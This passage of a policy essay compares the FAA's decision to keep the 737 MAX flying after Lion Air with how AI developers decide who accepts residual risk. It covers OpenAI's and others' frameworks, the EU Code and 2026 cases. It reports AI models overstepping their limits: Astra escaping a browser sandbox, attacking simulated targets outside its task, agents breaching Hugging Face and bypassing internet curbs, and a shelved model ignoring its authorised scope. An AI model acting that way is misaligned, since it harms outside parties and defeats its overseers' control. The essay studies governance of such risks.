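The FAA expected Boeing's redesign of MCAS by July 2019, a date the committee took from a timeline by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Boeing was aiming for 12 April. The December decision therefore covered a few months of flying by a much smaller fleet, rather than 30 years, and the forecast can be scaled down to match.

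If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the forecast rate is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet reached 387 aircraft in March 2019. A fleet of that size would accumulate about 240 aircraft-years between the board's meeting and the end of July, which gives a 2.5% chance of a crash.

If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the crash rate was about 3.5 per 100 million flight hours, 35 times the limit the FAA sets for catastrophic failures when it certifies a new design. An official who saw the risk as 1 in 40 might have thought it bearable for a short time, given the disruption of grounding hundreds of airliners.

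### One pilot in a hundred

For the forecast, the FAA also assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake. If the other inputs stay the same, the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to that share.

| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Fatal crashes in 30 years | Chance of a crash by the end of July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.5% |
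| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 72% |

A simulator test in 2012 gave Boeing evidence that 1 in 100 was too optimistic. One of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. One slow test pilot doesn't establish a failure rate, but the result should have prompted Boeing to test more pilots.

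The Lion Air crash itself gave the FAA reason to consider a higher failure rate. At the time, the MAX had been certified for only 19 months and about 240 were in service, so the fleet had flown at most about 380 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 4%. The directive might have improved pilots' responses after the crash, but it only reminded them of a procedure they were already supposed to know.

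In 2023 the inspector general reported that the FAA still lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The Senate committee had also found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification.

### Who let the fleet keep flying

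The FAA decided that the MAX could keep flying with two interim measures, the emergency directive and a bulletin from Boeing. Both relied on pilots to recover from a fault in the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, confirmed this to the House committee's staff. When they said the FAA had decided the changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." He argued that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other situations.

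It is much less clear who accepted the forecast risk. Bahrami said he knew the TARAM process but not the details of this analysis. The committee asked the FAA who had known about the analysis at the time, and the FAA replied only that the staff who prepared it had given interviews. The committee never learned which senior leaders knew.

The current definition of when acceptance occurs dates from the 2023 revision of the FAA's order, so it did not apply in 2018. By that definition, the FAA accepted the risk when it let the fleet keep flying. Whoever holds Bahrami's post is now among the officials who may accept a high risk that crosses divisions. But a certification fault like this one could still be handled within his division, where staff would use TARAM and the division's own rules.

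The risk also grew after the decision. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which enlarged the fleet by more than half, and each one added exposure to a fault that the FAA knew about. A new aircraft type with this fault would have needed fresh approval, but the FAA had already certified the MAX, so deliveries continued. Halting them would have limited the exposure without grounding the aircraft already in service.

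Officials may not have thought they were taking a gamble. When Bahrami and his colleagues briefed the committee's leaders on 14 February 2019, they called the crash a "one-off" and mostly blamed the pilots. An unfinished FAA review of MCAS, dated six days earlier, had found no rule violations by Boeing. Stephen Dickson, who later led the FAA, told a hearing that the agency hadn't really known the root cause of the crash, but he said in later written answers that it had known about the faulty sensor and its effect on MCAS.

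### March 2019

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after take-off. The next day the FAA notified foreign regulators that the model could keep flying. By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere had grounded it, but that evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said there was "no basis" for grounding it in the United States.

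Boeing called Bahrami on the morning of 13 March and showed him that the flight paths of the two aircraft were similar, and that a part from the wreckage indicated the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m.

Accounts of those three days differ. According to AP (2023), the inspector general's 2023 report found that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the MAX soon after the second crash, but top officials overruled them while sorting out raw data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes the same events as a wait for better data rather than a rejection of staff advice. Either way, the FAA required much stronger evidence to stop the flights than to let them continue. It had already forecast another fatal crash, so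 a second one resembling the first was less of a surprise than its statements implied.

When the grounding ended after 20 months, the FAA ordered design changes and kept more decisions for itself. It had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training, and it retained the authority to certify each aircraft built during the grounding.

### What rank and a number couldn't fix

The FAA had a risk estimate and officials senior enough to ground the fleet. But the people who produced it had no good data on pilots, and the committee found no evidence that the estimate reached top officials. A system that requires more senior officials to accept higher risks works only if someone gives the right official both the estimate and the assumption it depends on most.

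Requiring Bahrami's signature might not have changed the outcome. He trusted pilots to handle the fault, so he might well have signed a memo that gave a 1 in 40 chance of a crash before the fix. But he would have had to read the forecast first, and investigators could later have asked him why he accepted the risk. A memo that also gave the 22% and 72% figures would have been harder to sign, because he would have seen how much the forecast depended on an untested assumption.

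The inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its overall risk assessment process, HSToday reported, so better compliance with procedure wouldn't have been enough. The process itself needed work, because the FAA hadn't updated the guidance in more than a decade and its engineers weren't all following the same version.

Congress ordered a separate review by the National Academy of Sciences, which made 13 recommendations, FLYING reported. The reviewers said it was critical for senior leaders to understand the results when a potentially unsafe condition has serious consequences. They also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in TARAM, according to *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*. A manager who wants a second opinion on an estimate may therefore have nowhere to get one.

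A monitoring plan with a target could have helped by December 2018. For example, the FAA could have required simulator trials with ordinary airline crews within a month, and agreed in advance to ground the fleet if more than, say, 1 crew in 20 failed to recover. This would have tested the weakest input without waiting for another accident.

The FAA has since faced a similar choice on the same aircraft. In 2023 bird strikes damaged the engines of two 737 MAX 8s, and a device meant to protect the engine let oil mist and irritating fumes into the aircraft. FAA offices disagreed about whether to adopt interim changes, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. The Corrective Action Review Board, which had the final say, required a redesign but declined to change take-off procedures in the meantime. Accident investigators objected that the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement",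 according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general found that the board hadn't addressed all their concerns. FOD News, a trade site, says the board decided in November 2024 and expects the software fix to reach the whole fleet no earlier than mid-2028.

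## Who accepts the remaining risk at AI developers

At the main AI developers, the chief executive or a small group of senior managers decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The FAA refers larger risks to more senior officials, but the developers' frameworks have no similar rule. Boards mostly oversee the process, and the public usually learns of a decision after the company has made it.

### Decision rights in five frameworks

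OpenAI has the most detailed procedure. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and the second must also assess the residual risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

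| Framework | Who advises | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Oversees, and may reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of a decision to proceed before the company acts on it |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No separate adviser | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | None stated |
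| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | None stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | None stated | Nobody named, though xAI intends to appoint "risk owners" to reduce each risk | None stated |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who makes sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy in February 2026, and the other companies also revise their frameworks often.

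The lack of a ladder that sends greater risks to more senior managers matters less when the chief executive decides, since no manager is more senior. The problem is cases that never reach the chief executive. OpenAI's procedure covers releases with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address, so someone has to estimate the model's abilities before anyone senior looks at the risk. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The FAA has the same weakness, because an official who underrates a hazard also sends it to too junior a manager.

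The chief executive may also reject the group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. But OpenAI's list of what it will publish doesn't include advice the chief executive rejected, so outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

### Managing a risk and accepting it

Under Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, a developer must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The AI Office presumes that a company complies if it arranges them as follows:

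- **Oversight:** a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the company's risk processes.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
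- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or a similar body whether the processes are adequate, with help from outside auditors "as appropriate".

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. When Stelling and colleagues grade frameworks, they look for similar structures, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee.

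None of the four responsibilities gives its holder the authority to accept a risk. Suppose the head of product owns the cyber risk of a new model. The chief risk officer thinks the filters are too weak, the head of audit confirms that staff ran every test correctly, and the board committee has reviewed the process. All four have done their jobs, and the company still doesn't know whether it may launch. Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, but doesn't specify who decides this. Measure 8.1 doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto either.

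In aviation, an FAA official who promises to install a safeguard has not thereby accepted the risk that remains. If an AI developer treats its "risk owner" as the person who accepts the risk, the head of product may accept a risk in order to launch a product.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret these duties, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, under which courts read a rule so that it has practical effect. The study then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist.

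Those methods support a stronger reading of the Code than its wording alone does. Dividing responsibility is meant to keep unacceptable models from going ahead, which is hard if nobody is accountable for the decision. Measure 1.1 already requires a framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility. A developer could add one sentence to that framework naming who may accept each level of risk and who takes over if that person has a conflict of interest.

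#### A safety chief who also runs research

OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety staff in July 2026 strained the rule that separates monitoring from research. Its safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

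Chen's argument has some force, because engineers who see a model only in its last week can do little except delay it. But if Glaese were also the executive who monitors systemic risk under the Code, OpenAI would lose the presumption that it complies with Measure 8.1. OpenAI could still give the monitoring job to somebody else, such as its head of preparedness, a post it has kept, or try to show that another arrangement works equally well. OpenAI says its safety work is in line with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

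### Four decisions from 2026

Four decisions from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much of this process outsiders could see.

| Decision | What the company judged | Criterion | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | "We", in its announcement | Published test results and some outside tests |
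| OpenAI pauses training | Security of its training and testing environments | New internal requirements | "We" | Little beyond its own announcements |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model stays within its authorised scope | No published passing score | No person named | Press reports |
| Anthropic rates Claude Opus 5.5 | Risk from misalignment, meaning aims its developers didn't intend | A rating of "low" | Anthropic | Its system card, the safety document published with a model |

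#### The release of Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

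OpenAI based its case for release partly on how often the model, Astra, refuses. Astra turned down 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, to 8.5%. If each attempt against this layer alone had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses classifiers that screen for abuse and tighter limits on high-risk accounts, so the real figure should be lower. To check whether the risk was "sufficiently" small, an outsider would need the success rate against all the layers together and a limit set beforehand.

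OpenAI specified what safeguards a Critical model needs only after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, in the weeks before it released the model. This was better than releasing Astra under the old rules. But the people who defined "adequate" already knew what Astra could do and what their safeguards could achieve.

The evidence on Astra's conduct was mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of about 0.3%. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute later reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release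 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tests differed and the public version has its classifiers switched on. But they show why outside tests are useful, since OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and it did worse than its predecessor on the institute's test. The findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, although OpenAI may have seen them earlier.

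OpenAI limited the risk it accepted by at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders planned later. In aviation terms, the restriction reduces exposure. It also means the company accepted two different risks, one for the public and another for the testers, in a single announcement.

#### Pauses, and the work that continued

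After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Glaese told reporters staff could not continue until the work met the new requirements. Glaese, an executive responsible for research, was publicly defending a halt to it, which counts against assuming that such executives always favour speed.

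Smaller projects resumed under tighter controls while larger ones waited. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it declared Astra itself Critical. In September it paused again, halting all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

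Under the FAA's rule, a manager who knows of a hazard and lets the operation continue has accepted the risk, even without signing anything. By that standard, OpenAI accepted a risk each time it allowed a run to start or resume, and again in July when it let a model take part in a hacking evaluation without monitoring. Somebody made each of those decisions, and the company should be able to name that person and give the reasons, whether or not the decision was right.

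OpenAI's framework only partly achieves this. A model rated High needs security controls during development, but it is at release that OpenAI judges whether the risk is "sufficiently" small. Models rated High for cybersecurity also need safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Somebody would have to decide whether, for example, running 1,200 agents in one evaluation counts as large-scale. The first safety review that OpenAI described in November comes when a model moves from research to use by staff, after training has begun and some of the testing has been done.

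A developer could adopt aviation's practice by issuing a written risk acceptance for each major run. An invented example might read: "Until 15 September, up to 200 agents may work on this evaluation without internet access. The head of security accepts the risk. The run stops if an agent reaches any outside system." The note would take minutes to write, and its expiry date would keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent unnoticed.

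European law may eventually require something similar. Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Virkkunen has defended the AI Act by saying that its rules cover a model's life cycle. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission official's statement to reporters that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model escapes.

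#### A model withheld and a model rated "low"

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer refusing a risk. It also left outsiders with less to examine than a release would have, because a signatory of the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market.

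After shelving a release, a company still has to decide whether to use the model internally. Staff might use it to write code or supervise other models, and a model that ignores its limits is dangerous there too. If OpenAI allows that, it accepts a risk for its own systems that it refused for its customers. This could be reasonable, since a company can monitor its own staff's use more closely.

Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 is an estimate of the risk, which Anthropic accepted by deciding to release the model. A low probability of a very large harm can still be too high, though a reader who sees "low" in a system card may take it to mean that the risk is acceptable. Like "unlikely" in the Code, "low" on its own doesn't specify a rate, so two readers could agree with the rating and disagree about the release.

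### Should a developer judge its own risk?

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models best. OpenAI's staff watched Astra break out of a browser before the public had access to the model. The company also acted quickly. Evaluations over a few days in early August led it to conclude one night that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, and it told the public the next day. It sometimes decided against its commercial interest, as the pauses and the shelved release show.

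The decision-makers at AI developers work for the company that profits from the launch. OpenAI's advisory group aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This helps avoid needless delay, but it also pressures the group to ask for less. The people who may be harmed have no say. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders in which three non-profit groups wrote that AI systems had also attacked European IT systems during the year.

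Developers' expertise makes them well placed to estimate a risk, but it doesn't tell them how much danger other people should bear. The need to react quickly is a reason to let people at the company stop a run at once, but the company rarely needs to start one overnight. A framework could therefore let any of several executives halt a run, and require agreement from someone outside research and product before it continues. The FAA did the reverse in March 2019, when it wanted stronger evidence to ground the 737 MAX than to keep it flying.

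The drawback of that asymmetry is that an unnecessary halt would keep Astra from people defending networks altogether, while OpenAI expects the model's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including theirs. A company could limit the harm by requiring others to review any halt within a set period, such as two weeks.

### Evaluators, the AI Office and auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators embedded in a company could watch training and internal use, when there may not yet be a Model Report. They would improve the estimate of risk and might be able to warn a regulator. But unless their agreement gives them a veto, the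 company still accepts the risk.

Much depends on the terms embedded evaluators work under, and the Code's rules for independent testing after release could apply to them too. Developers must give testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't count evaluators as independent if they depend on the developer financially, so those on the company's payroll wouldn't qualify. A regulator or an industry fund could pay them instead.

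The AI Office can examine more of the decision. A Model Report must describe how the developer decided to proceed, so officials could ask who accepted the risk and who objected. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check the developer's scoring, and can demand more. The Commission can ask a scientific panel of 60 experts for help.

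The review still starts from the developer's own account, usually on the day of release. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that officials have limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to worrying results. It adds that evaluations of biological risk cover trusted-access programmes, the kind of arrangement OpenAI chose for Astra's cyber tools, less consistently. In the open letter to EU leaders, signatories similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

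Audits are the least developed of the three remedies. The Code asks for external assurance only "as appropriate". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September includes an external auditor but is voluntary. A mandatory audit could establish whether the advisory group had seen the safeguards report before the chief executive approved a launch, or whether anyone had changed a passing score after seeing the results. But the auditor would have no standard for judging whether a developer had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. The US inspector general faced a related problem after the MAX crashes, when he found that the FAA had acted in line with its process but that the process needed work.
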